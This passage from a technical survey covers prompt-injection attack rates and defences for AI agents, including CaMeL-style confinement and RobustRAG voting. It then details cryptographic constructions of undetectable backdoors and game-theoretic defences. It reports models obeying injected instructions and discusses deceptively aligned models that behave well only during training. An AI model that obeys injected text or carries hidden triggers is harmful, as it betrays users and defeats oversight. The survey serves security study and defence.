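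Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of trained defences with the history of image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of altered images didn't protect a classifier against new alterations. Computing fresh attacks against the current model throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack included. Many successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

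### Measurements from 2026

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with the security firm Gray Swan, several AI developers, and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a file, and in most scenarios had to make the model take a specific harmful action without any sign of it in the final answer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate stayed about the same throughout the competition, so the participants don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

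Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker often wouldn't. But the rate also counts every clumsy first try, which lowers it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the same model did much worse on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

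Gray Swan has held further rounds, the latest in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and developers now test new models on attacks collected from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses 1,130 of these attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810. Both cards estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
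|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not tested |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 8.5% |

Both companies' newer models are clearly better than their predecessors on the same attacks. But GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in the two columns, so Opus 5's 2.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra that had them.

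OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps producing new injections, which is consistent with the lesson from image classifiers. On OpenAI's internal tests of text from outside sources, GPT-Red's success rate fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra. Those tests use the same family of attacker as the training, which probably explains part of the gap between 0.21% and the results on Gray Swan's attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

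How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 30 attempts would almost always be enough. Attacks must therefore have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others, however many times the attacker tried.

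The most striking improvement is in web browsing. VentureBeat put the hijacking rate for Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent at 31% before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, zero hijackings in 129 scenarios is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios. That bound doesn't apply to different kinds of scenarios, which an attacker can look for.

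### Fixing the plan before reading the email

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system meant to stay safe even if a model obeys an injected instruction. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's suggestion to divide the work between two models. One plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

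*CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes an extension of the system and describes how the original works. Suppose a user writes, "Pay the invoice that Marsh Plumbing emailed me this week."

1. The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, starts to run the program and fetches the email.
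3. The second model, which CaMeL keeps in quarantine, reads the email and returns two values, £480 and an account number. If the email also contains an order to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards anything.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. Both values here came from an outside sender's email.
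5. Before making the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that someone wrote in advance. The policy looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A cautious policy would deny any payment to an account number taken from an email, and the user would have to approve it.

The first three steps prevent the email from determining which tools run. The tags and policies are needed because the email can still determine the values passed to those tools. The protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection, since neither model has to recognise an attack.

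The system's protection depends on its policies. Suppose the bank's policy allows payments to account numbers from emails as long as the amount is under £1,000. A fraudster who sends a convincing invoice for £480 in the plumber's name will get paid. The system followed the plan and broke no rule, but the data was false. A policy that allows payments only to saved accounts would stop this, but the real plumber could still inflate the bill.

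*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured this weakness on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. The attacks planted false data instead of instructions and succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence. With the two-model design alone, they still succeeded 25.0% of the time because the quarantined model sometimes extracted the wrong values. Adding the normal tags and policies reduced this only to 23.1%. A strict mode reduced it to zero, but the researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a benchmark.

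Strict mode also tracks influence that passes through the program's decisions. For example, a plan might pay a £50 late fee if the email says the bill is overdue. The user set the £50, so the amount is tagged as trusted, but the email determines whether the payment happens. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which CaMeL never marks the affected value as untrusted because a branch of the program doesn't run. A similar system, FIDES, is designed not to track some of this influence when it protects secrets.

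CaMeL also assumes that the request itself is trustworthy, which may be false when the request comes from another agent that has already read hostile text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines this problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents doing a browsing task found a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none.

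The design makes the agent less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss on AgentDojo tasks as comparatively modest, and the security as substantially better than that of filtering or prompting. But the planning model can't write a program for a request such as "do whatever is on the list Anna sent me", because the steps are in text it isn't allowed to read. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026).

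Lighter designs leave the agent unchanged and check its tool calls against explicit permissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a reported drop in the success rate of injections on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with one such design, Progent. As with CaMeL, these checks do not stop an attack that stays within the permissions.

### Answers that one document can't decide

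Many assistants only need to answer a question from pages that a search returns. For this case, Xiang and colleagues developed RobustRAG, which applies the idea behind majority-vote certificates to the pages a model reads at the time of use. The model answers the question separately from each page or small group of pages, so a malicious page can affect only its own group's answer.

Free-text answers are hard to count as votes, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the keywords whose counts are above a threshold and has the model write a final answer from them, without seeing the pages again. Suppose seven of ten pages lead to answers containing "Everest", two are irrelevant, and an attacker's page leads to an answer containing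 "Fuji". If the threshold is three, "Fuji" is discarded, whatever else the attacker's page contains. The attacker can still change whether keywords with counts near the threshold are kept, but this allows only a limited number of keyword lists, and the verifier can check the final answer for each.

A second version adds the groups' probabilities for each possible next token. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so one corrupted group can change a token's total by at most 1.

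On questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. Xiang and colleagues could prove for 38% of the questions that the answer would stay correct under attack. In their main experiments, the attacker controls one of ten pages. The attacker can put anything on that page, including injected instructions, and may know the whole system.

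The proof holds only if useful pages outnumber malicious ones. The PoisonedRAG attack described earlier planted five documents per question, and if a search returns all five among its ten results, a certificate against one malicious page gives no guarantee. Searches on some of the Pravda network's topics may return mostly propaganda, and then a vote would favour the false story. Reading pages separately also works less well when an answer combines facts from several pages. If one page gives a company's revenue and another its costs, no single page supports an answer about its profit.

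### Training or confinement

Developers and security researchers disagree about whether training can ever make injection a minor problem. Optimists can point to the fall in attack success rates between successive models, and The Decoder asks whether Opus 5 has solved the problem for browsers. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several model families. They take this as a sign of a basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

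Opus 5 resisted 99.8% of single attempts on Gray Swan's attacks, but someone with access to the model can try many texts privately and publish only one that works. Anthropic points out that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. Its products also check what the model reads and, in some cases, the tool calls it makes. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both checks independently. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters, so this claim needs testing against attackers who target both checks at once.

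Confinement avoids this contest over wording, but someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do. That is practical for an agent that pays invoices, but much less so for an assistant that must handle anything in an inbox. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, but better planning doesn't help when the necessary steps appear only in the untrusted text.

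The two approaches can also support each other. A quarantined model trained to resist injection will return fewer false account numbers, and a policy can still require approval for any payment to a new account. A developer could reserve approval rules for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and rely on training for the rest. The user then has fewer requests to approve and is more likely to read each one.

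## Backdoors that cannot be detected

Approval rules and restricted tools limit what a compromised model can do, but a buyer would usually prefer to find a backdoor before deploying the model. Cryptographers have shown that this can be impossible. They designed backdoors for which whole classes of tests, and in one case every possible test, provably do little better than chance at distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean one. To plant such a backdoor, an attacker must control the model's weights or the random numbers used in training, so the threat comes from dishonest suppliers. The proofs don't cover attackers who can only publish web pages.

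### Three strengths of undetectability

A backdoor is undetectable only in comparison with some honest way of training. Suppose a supplier tosses a coin, delivers an honestly trained model on heads and a backdoored one on tails, and the customer runs a test to find out which it was. The test's advantage is

Pr[the test flags a backdoored model] − Pr[the test flags an honest model].

With an advantage of a, the customer guesses right with probability ½ + a/2. Goldwasser and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to define the first two of these strengths, and later work added the third:

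- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient test that only queries the model has a negligible advantage.
- It is white-box undetectable if the same is true of efficient tests that also read the weights.
- It is statistically undetectable if no test has more than a small advantage, even one that reads the weights and has unlimited computing time.

The technical meanings of "efficient" and "negligible" here both depend on a security parameter n, such as the length of a cryptographic key. The running time of an efficient test grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The theorems therefore describe what happens as n grows and don't give the odds of detecting a backdoor in a model of a particular size.

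### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a trigger that works like a combination lock. The planter divides the input's values into n groups and adds a component to the network that checks each group against a secret list of n bits. Each bit specifies whether its group must have an odd or an even number of non-negative values. If the planter picks the list at random, an input passes all n checks with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so testers will practically never find a trigger by chance. The planter can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most n values. But anyone who reads the weights can find the list, and a customer who collects enough triggers can work it out.

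A digital signature makes a better lock. Signature schemes use two keys. The owner of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one in a reasonable time without the secret key. Snoogle, the dishonest firm that trains a bank's loan model, could use such a scheme as follows:

1. Snoogle trains the loan model honestly and generates a pair of keys.
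2. It adds a component that reads each application as three parts: a message w (most of the application), a single bit y, and a signature σ.
3. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the component overrides the model and outputs the decision y. Otherwise the model's own answer stands.
4. For a customer who pays, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature into the least important digits of the application.

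The altered model differs from the original only on applications with a valid signature, so a tester who found such an application would have forged a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help, because they contain only the public key. To determine whether changing those digits can reverse a decision, a branch-and-bound verifier would have to find a forgery or rule out every possible signature.

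Seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone make others, because standard signature schemes remain secure even against an attacker who can obtain signatures on any number of messages of their choice. A fraud investigator with a thousand doctored applications couldn't use them to doctor another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. It also prevents Snoogle's customers from reselling the service.

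The input needs room for the signature, however. Common signature schemes need several hundred bits. A photograph can easily hold that many, but the last three digits of a loan amount hold only about ten. If Snoogle could use only those digits, the bank could try all 1,000 combinations.

The construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on that assumption. But the backdoor is undetectable only to black-box tests. An expert who reads the weights may recognise the component that checks signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it in their main construction. They also describe a version, based on particular signature schemes, that fits into four layers and looks more like an ordinary network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

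Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Training changes a weight only if a slight change to it would affect the output on the training examples. None of those examples carries a valid signature, so the signature component typically stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to freeze a whole network by running three copies side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so training leaves every weight unchanged. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it didn't change, so a careful attacker would protect only the backdoor this way.

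### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction from 2022 is white-box undetectable. It applies to random Fourier features, an older and simpler method than training a deep network. The model is

output = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input. The developer draws the lists of numbers gᵢ from a bell curve and the shifts bᵢ at random, leaves both fixed, and trains only the final weights wᵢ.

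The planter picks a secret list of numbers s, and then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, and half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine:

cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + s) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the output does too, whatever weights training produced. Whoever plants the backdoor can use the customer's own data and follow the prescribed algorithm exactly after the first random draw.

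The doctored gᵢ lie in thin parallel layers, which is why cryptographers call them "Gaussian pancakes", but they look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know s. Any efficient test for the backdoor would also detect the pancakes, and earlier work had proved that an efficient test for the pancakes would solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. The backdoor is therefore undetectable even to a customer who has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, based on a different hardness assumption.

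This backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who has one input from both before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get s, then reverse the output for any other input.

The result also limits robustness certificates. An efficient, sound verifier must reject the backdoored model at any radius large enough to include s, because adding s reverses nearly every answer. If the verifier accepted honestly trained models noticeably more often than backdoored ones, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, and no such test exists. It must therefore also reject nearly all honest models of this type, including those that are robust. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the same would apply to any future robust training method that has an undetectable backdoor. Certificates from branch and bound are consistent with this result because they concern networks for which nobody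 has proved such a backdoor, and because branch and bound may take exponentially long. Certificates from randomised smoothing are consistent with it too, since they apply to a different function, the vote over noisy copies of the input.

Knowing s may give an attacker very little advantage, though. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that an efficient attacker who doesn't know s can find stronger adversarial examples in these cosine models than s provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that s is a much smaller change than naturally occurring adversarial examples require, but had not analysed how well an outsider could do. The proof of undetectability still holds, but anybody could have manipulated a bank that used such a model, and Snoogle would have had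 no real advantage to sell. The criticism doesn't affect the signature construction, where outsiders provably can't make the triggers.

### Hiding the signature check

Of the two backdoors constructed in 2022, the signature backdoor is hard to copy but may be visible in the weights, while the cosine backdoor is invisible but easy to copy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that is both invisible and hard to copy when the supplier obfuscates the model before delivery.

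Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can follow how. An honest supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated forms apart. The honest supplier converts the trained network into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

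The guarantee doesn't apply directly, because the backdoored circuit gives different outputs on triggers. The proof deals with this through an intermediate circuit:

1. The backdoor opens only if a part of the input, fed through a pseudorandom generator, produces a number stored in the circuit. The generator turns λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.
2. Replace the stored number with a truly random one. No efficient test can notice the change.
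3. There are 2^(2λ) numbers of that length, and the generator can produce at most 2^λ of them. The random number is almost certainly not among them, so no input can open the backdoor any more.
4. The circuit now computes the same function as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

A signature check inside the backdoor makes the triggers impossible to copy, as before.

For images or financial data, the attacker puts the trigger in the least significant digits. Text has no such digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker can hide a code in an ordinary-looking prompt. In their example, a correctly spelled word means 0 and a common typo means 1. They leave open whether such a backdoor can also resist copying.

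The constructions have been described as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use, and that the honest models used for comparison are themselves unnatural. A customer can also avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models, because the theorem shows only that a backdoored obfuscated network is indistinguishable from an honest obfuscated one, not that either resembles a network straight out of training.

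In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and others brought cryptographic circuits to transformers. As the title indicates, the aim is to stop a checker from eliciting the hidden behaviour. This differs from hiding the circuit, because a checker might notice a suspicious structure in the weights and still be unable to activate it. Bogdanov and colleagues count the paper among those that, to their knowledge, don't prove undetectability.

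### A backdoor that survives unlimited computing power

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved the strongest form of undetectability for a family of deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries are random draws from a bell curve, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers, taken together as a function g, preserve distances within bounds. For some fixed α and β, the distance between g(u) and g(v) is always at least α and at most β times the distance between u and v.
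- The inputs consist of whole numbers in a limited range, such as brightness levels from 0 to 255.

A random first layer of this kind is an established way to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between data points.

The planter picks a random pattern z of n entries, each +1 or −1. For an ordinary random row a, the product a·z is typically around √n. The planter instead draws every row so that the product is at most about √n · 2^(−n/m). Then

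A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, and the outputs nearly coincide.

An honestly generated matrix almost always has such patterns too. A random pattern meets the limit for one row with probability roughly 2^(−n/m), and for all m rows with probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ patterns, some can be expected to work. The planter has the advantage of already knowing one, while a method for finding one in a given matrix would again solve hard lattice problems. The third condition is necessary here because, if inputs could take any real value, anyone could use simple algebra to find changes that the first layer ignores completely.

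Planting slightly distorts the odds. A matrix with twice the average number of suitable patterns comes up twice as often as it would without planting. But the number of patterns varies little from one matrix to another, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that any test's advantage in telling planted matrices from ordinary ones is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. All later steps of training follow the normal procedure, so the limit also applies to the finished network.

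A simple test comes close to that limit: the customer adds up the squares of all the entries in A. Fixing the products with z slightly reduces the variation in the entries, which lowers the total by about m on average. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the total averages about 999,900 with a backdoor and 1,000,000 without, but its standard deviation is about 1,400. A customer who guesses from this total is right about 51.4% of the time.

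That is a poor result for one model, but the advantage isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and testing more models increases it. If a supplier backdoors either all of its models or none, the same test run on 1,000 of them would be right about 87% of the time, provided each model has its own first layer, because models that share a first layer count as only one sample.

To measure what the planter gains, Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor. It is the smallest difference in output that an efficient attacker without z can achieve between two inputs, divided by the largest difference between x and x + z. They prove that it is at least of order

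2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · D),

again up to small factors, where D = β/α measures how much the later layers distort distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 10²⁷/D. A common type of unit, the leaky ReLU, can distort distances by a factor of 100 per layer at its usual setting. Five such layers could therefore cost a factor of 10¹⁰ and still leave a strength of about 10¹⁷.

### What the planter can do with a collision

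Snoogle's backdoor uses a small change to the input to cause a large change in the output. Here the planter can add z many times over and the first layer will barely respond, so a large change to the input causes almost no change in the output. The theorem doesn't give the planter a way to turn a rejected loan into an approved one. But a system that compares images by their outputs could treat two clearly different pictures as the same, which might produce a false match or hide a real difference. The planter can't choose the second picture freely, since it is always the first one plus a multiple of z.

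Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. They trained a network that converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar items end up close together. A simple classifier using those numbers was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In their example, they added a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed another ankle boot. To keep the altered pixels within the permitted range, they first had to make the images greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

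The demonstration shows that the mechanism works in a trained network, but the theorem guarantees very little for a network of this size. The first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns, so 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is about 448, which puts the guaranteed strength below 1. The ratio √(m/n) is 0.57, and if the planted collision is nearly exact, the sum-of-squares test alone would identify the backdoor about 58% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact statistical distance for such sizes to future work.

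They also used a single layer with 100 columns to test how hard it is to find a pattern without the secret. The table gives the size of Az, which an attacker wants to make as small as possible.

| Rows (m) | Planted pattern | Best of three search methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

These collisions are far stronger than the theorem allows for. Honestly generated matrices of these sizes would almost never contain such a good pattern, so a checker with unlimited time could find it and expose the planter. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can do so, but they haven't proved it. In smaller experiments with up to 50 columns, a standard lattice algorithm recovered the planted pattern when they made the collision too exact.

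An honest developer could use the same secret to claim authorship. Anyone can check z with two queries, and nobody else could have produced it. This would show who created the first layer, but not which data the model learned from.

### Which attackers and models the proofs cover

The signature and obfuscation constructions require an attacker who can edit the finished model, and the cosine and matrix constructions require one who chooses the random numbers. None of them works for the attacker considered in the next section, who can only change labels or add training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods can find statistical traces of the poison.

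All four constructions depend on some computational problem being hard, but they would fail in different ways if someone solved that problem. An efficient method for the lattice problems could make the cosine backdoor detectable. The matrix backdoor would stay just as hard to detect, because the bound on the statistical distance holds regardless of computing power, but the planter would no longer be the only one who could find collisions. Such a breakthrough would also threaten much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, so a customer shouldn't count on one.

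Few commercial models belong to the families for which white-box undetectability has been proved. Developers normally train the first layer along with the rest. An ordinary ReLU outputs zero for every negative number, so it doesn't preserve distances as the matrix construction requires. A final layer that reduces everything to ten class scores doesn't either, so the Fashion-MNIST network produced lists of numbers and left the classification to a separate step. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two constructions from May 2026 for more practical image classifiers. One is undetectable to efficient tests under a hardness assumption, and the other has so far withstood several defences in experiments. A model outside the proven families may still have a backdoor that nobody can find, but there is no proof that it can't be found.

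The proofs also assume that the customer examines one finished model, sometimes with the training data and the random numbers, and has never seen a trigger. In the cosine and matrix constructions, one intercepted trigger input, together with the original input it was made from, would reveal the secret. The theorems don't imply that every backdoor is well hidden, and tests that can't find these backdoors may still find cruder ones.

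### What a customer can still do

The theorems show only that examining a model cannot reliably reveal whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to assume that it may contain one. Several defences still work without detecting the backdoor.

One defence is to disable a possible backdoor without looking for it. Randomised smoothing can do this if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger.

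Another option is to supervise the training. If the customer supplies the random numbers and the supplier proves that it used them in the agreed procedure, neither the cosine nor the matrix backdoor is possible. Such proofs take the supplier considerably more work than the training itself. They also require an agreed procedure to check against, which a customer doesn't have if it hires a supplier for its expertise and lets it decide how to train the model.

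Confinement doesn't depend on the contents of the weights. If an employee at the bank reviews every loan above £10,000, a signature hidden in an application can still get a smaller loan approved automatically, but a larger one needs the employee's approval.

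## When a planted trigger can be recovered or recognised

A bank that can't tell whether its loan model has a backdoor may still be able to spot a doctored application when one arrives. People use "detecting a backdoor" for four different tasks, and some are possible where others aren't:

- Telling that a model has a backdoor. The bank decides whether to accept the model before using it on anyone.
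- Finding one trigger. A tester produces an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, though not necessarily one the attacker had in mind.
- Reconstructing the trigger rule. The bank obtains its own function that says whether any given application is a trigger, so it can also block triggers that the attacker hasn't written yet.
- Recognising a trigger on arrival. The bank has one application in front of it and must decide whether to trust the model's answer.

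In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, participants received language models with planted triggers, along with the harmful strings that the triggers produced, and had to work out the trigger phrases. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that it was much easier to find phrases that produced the harmful strings than to find the planted ones. The best score for similarity to the true triggers was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). A tester who finds a working phrase knows that the model can misbehave, but not that anyone planted a backdoor, because the phrase may work by accident.

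### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the task of recognising a trigger on arrival. They define it as a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

1. The attacker picks a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
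3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the function and draw more examples from D, and must say which pair it received.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the defence.

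Suppose Snoogle sells a bank an honestly trained loan model. Later, an applicant whom Snoogle didn't choose offers it a bribe, and Snoogle sends the bank an update that approves this application and changes almost nothing else. The bank no longer has the old version. Because Snoogle may edit the weights however it likes, this game includes attacks that certificates against poisoned data don't cover.

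Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which the two differ, and either function could then be the honest one. The attacker must also commit to f before seeing the trigger. A small example from the paper shows why. Each function in the class approves exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible applications, and all applications are equally likely. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that approves only x* and an f* that approves only some other random application. Whether the defender received the honest pair or the backdoored one, the function would approve one random application and reject the unrelated one it came with, so no defence could do better than guess.

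If the attacker has to choose f first, f almost certainly rejects the random x*. The backdoored function must therefore approve x* and, since it can approve only one application, nothing else. The defender can flag any application that the function approves. This is a false alarm only if a random application is the one that f approves, which has probability 1 in 2ⁿ.

Snoogle's signature backdoor falls outside the game because Snoogle chooses the trigger when it writes the signature into the application. The attacker in the game is unusually strong in another respect, because it can choose the distribution. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out that this makes defence harder than in its own framework, where the distribution is fixed.

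### Retraining and taking a vote

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the VC dimension d of the class decides who wins. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

1 − (a constant) · d · ε,

or one half if that is larger, since the defender can always guess.

Their defence adapts the voting scheme that Hanneke and colleagues used against poisoned data. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, trains a fresh model on them, and runs the fresh model on the incoming input. If the sample contains no input on which f and f* differ, all its labels match f's, so the fresh model will probably label the incoming input as f would. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most of the fresh models disagree with the suspect model about it.

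A larger sample makes the fresh models more accurate but is more likely to include an altered answer. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) examples per sample, which keeps the chance of including an altered answer to about a fifth. With d = 10 and ε = one in a million, each sample has 200,000 examples. A fresh model trained only on unaltered answers is then wrong on at most 10/200,000 of inputs, or 0.005%. With enough votes, the defender loses the game at most about 0.015% of the time.

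No defence can do much better. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can flip only the trigger's label, and the defender cannot detect the change from the other labels.

For a neural network with 13 billion weights, d is at least roughly that large, so the theorem is useful only if the backdoor changes the answer to far fewer than one input in 13 billion. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase may well meet this condition, but the attacker chose the phrase, so the trigger isn't random. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, argues that if networks learn better in practice than bounds based on VC dimension suggest, the defence should improve too, because it relies on learning.

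The researchers were mainly interested in backdoors that arise without a human attacker. They worry that ordinary training might produce a model that behaves well only while it sees signs that it is in training. Such a model would respond to those signs, not to a random trigger, so a fresh model might learn the same behaviour for the same reasons. ARC therefore doubts that retraining would help. It suggests studying games in which the defender can also observe how the attacker built the function.

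### When computing time is limited

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. If an efficient PAC learning algorithm exists for the class, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. The defence may still take a lot of computation. For a 1% risk of losing, the defence in the proof uses 922 votes, each from a newly trained model.

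A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if nobody can learn it efficiently. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ functions that give random answers. Any two of them almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the honest one, and the defender wins without doing anything. But nobody can learn such a function efficiently, because its answers follow no pattern.

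For circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size is polynomial in n, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and the obfuscation described in the previous section exist. The attack starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't have its key. The attacker can "puncture" the key at x*. The punctured key still computes every other answer but reveals nothing about the answer at x*. The honest circuit is an obfuscated program that contains the full key. The backdoored one contains the punctured key and a stored answer for x*, which is the wrong one. Two changes lead from one circuit to the other:

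1. Replace the full key with the punctured key and store the correct answer for x*. The circuit still computes the same function, so obfuscation hides the change.
2. Flip the stored answer. Without the full key, the correct answer looks like a coin toss, so no efficient test can tell that this one is wrong.

An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the trigger. With the full key, the defender could detect the backdoor immediately, which is one reason ARC is interested in giving the defender information about how the function was made. The theorem shows that some circuits cannot be defended, but it does not show this for networks produced by ordinary training.

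### Defence without learning

For small decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that is much faster than learning. It assumes each input is a string of random bits and flags an input if the tree applies unusually many tests before reaching an answer.

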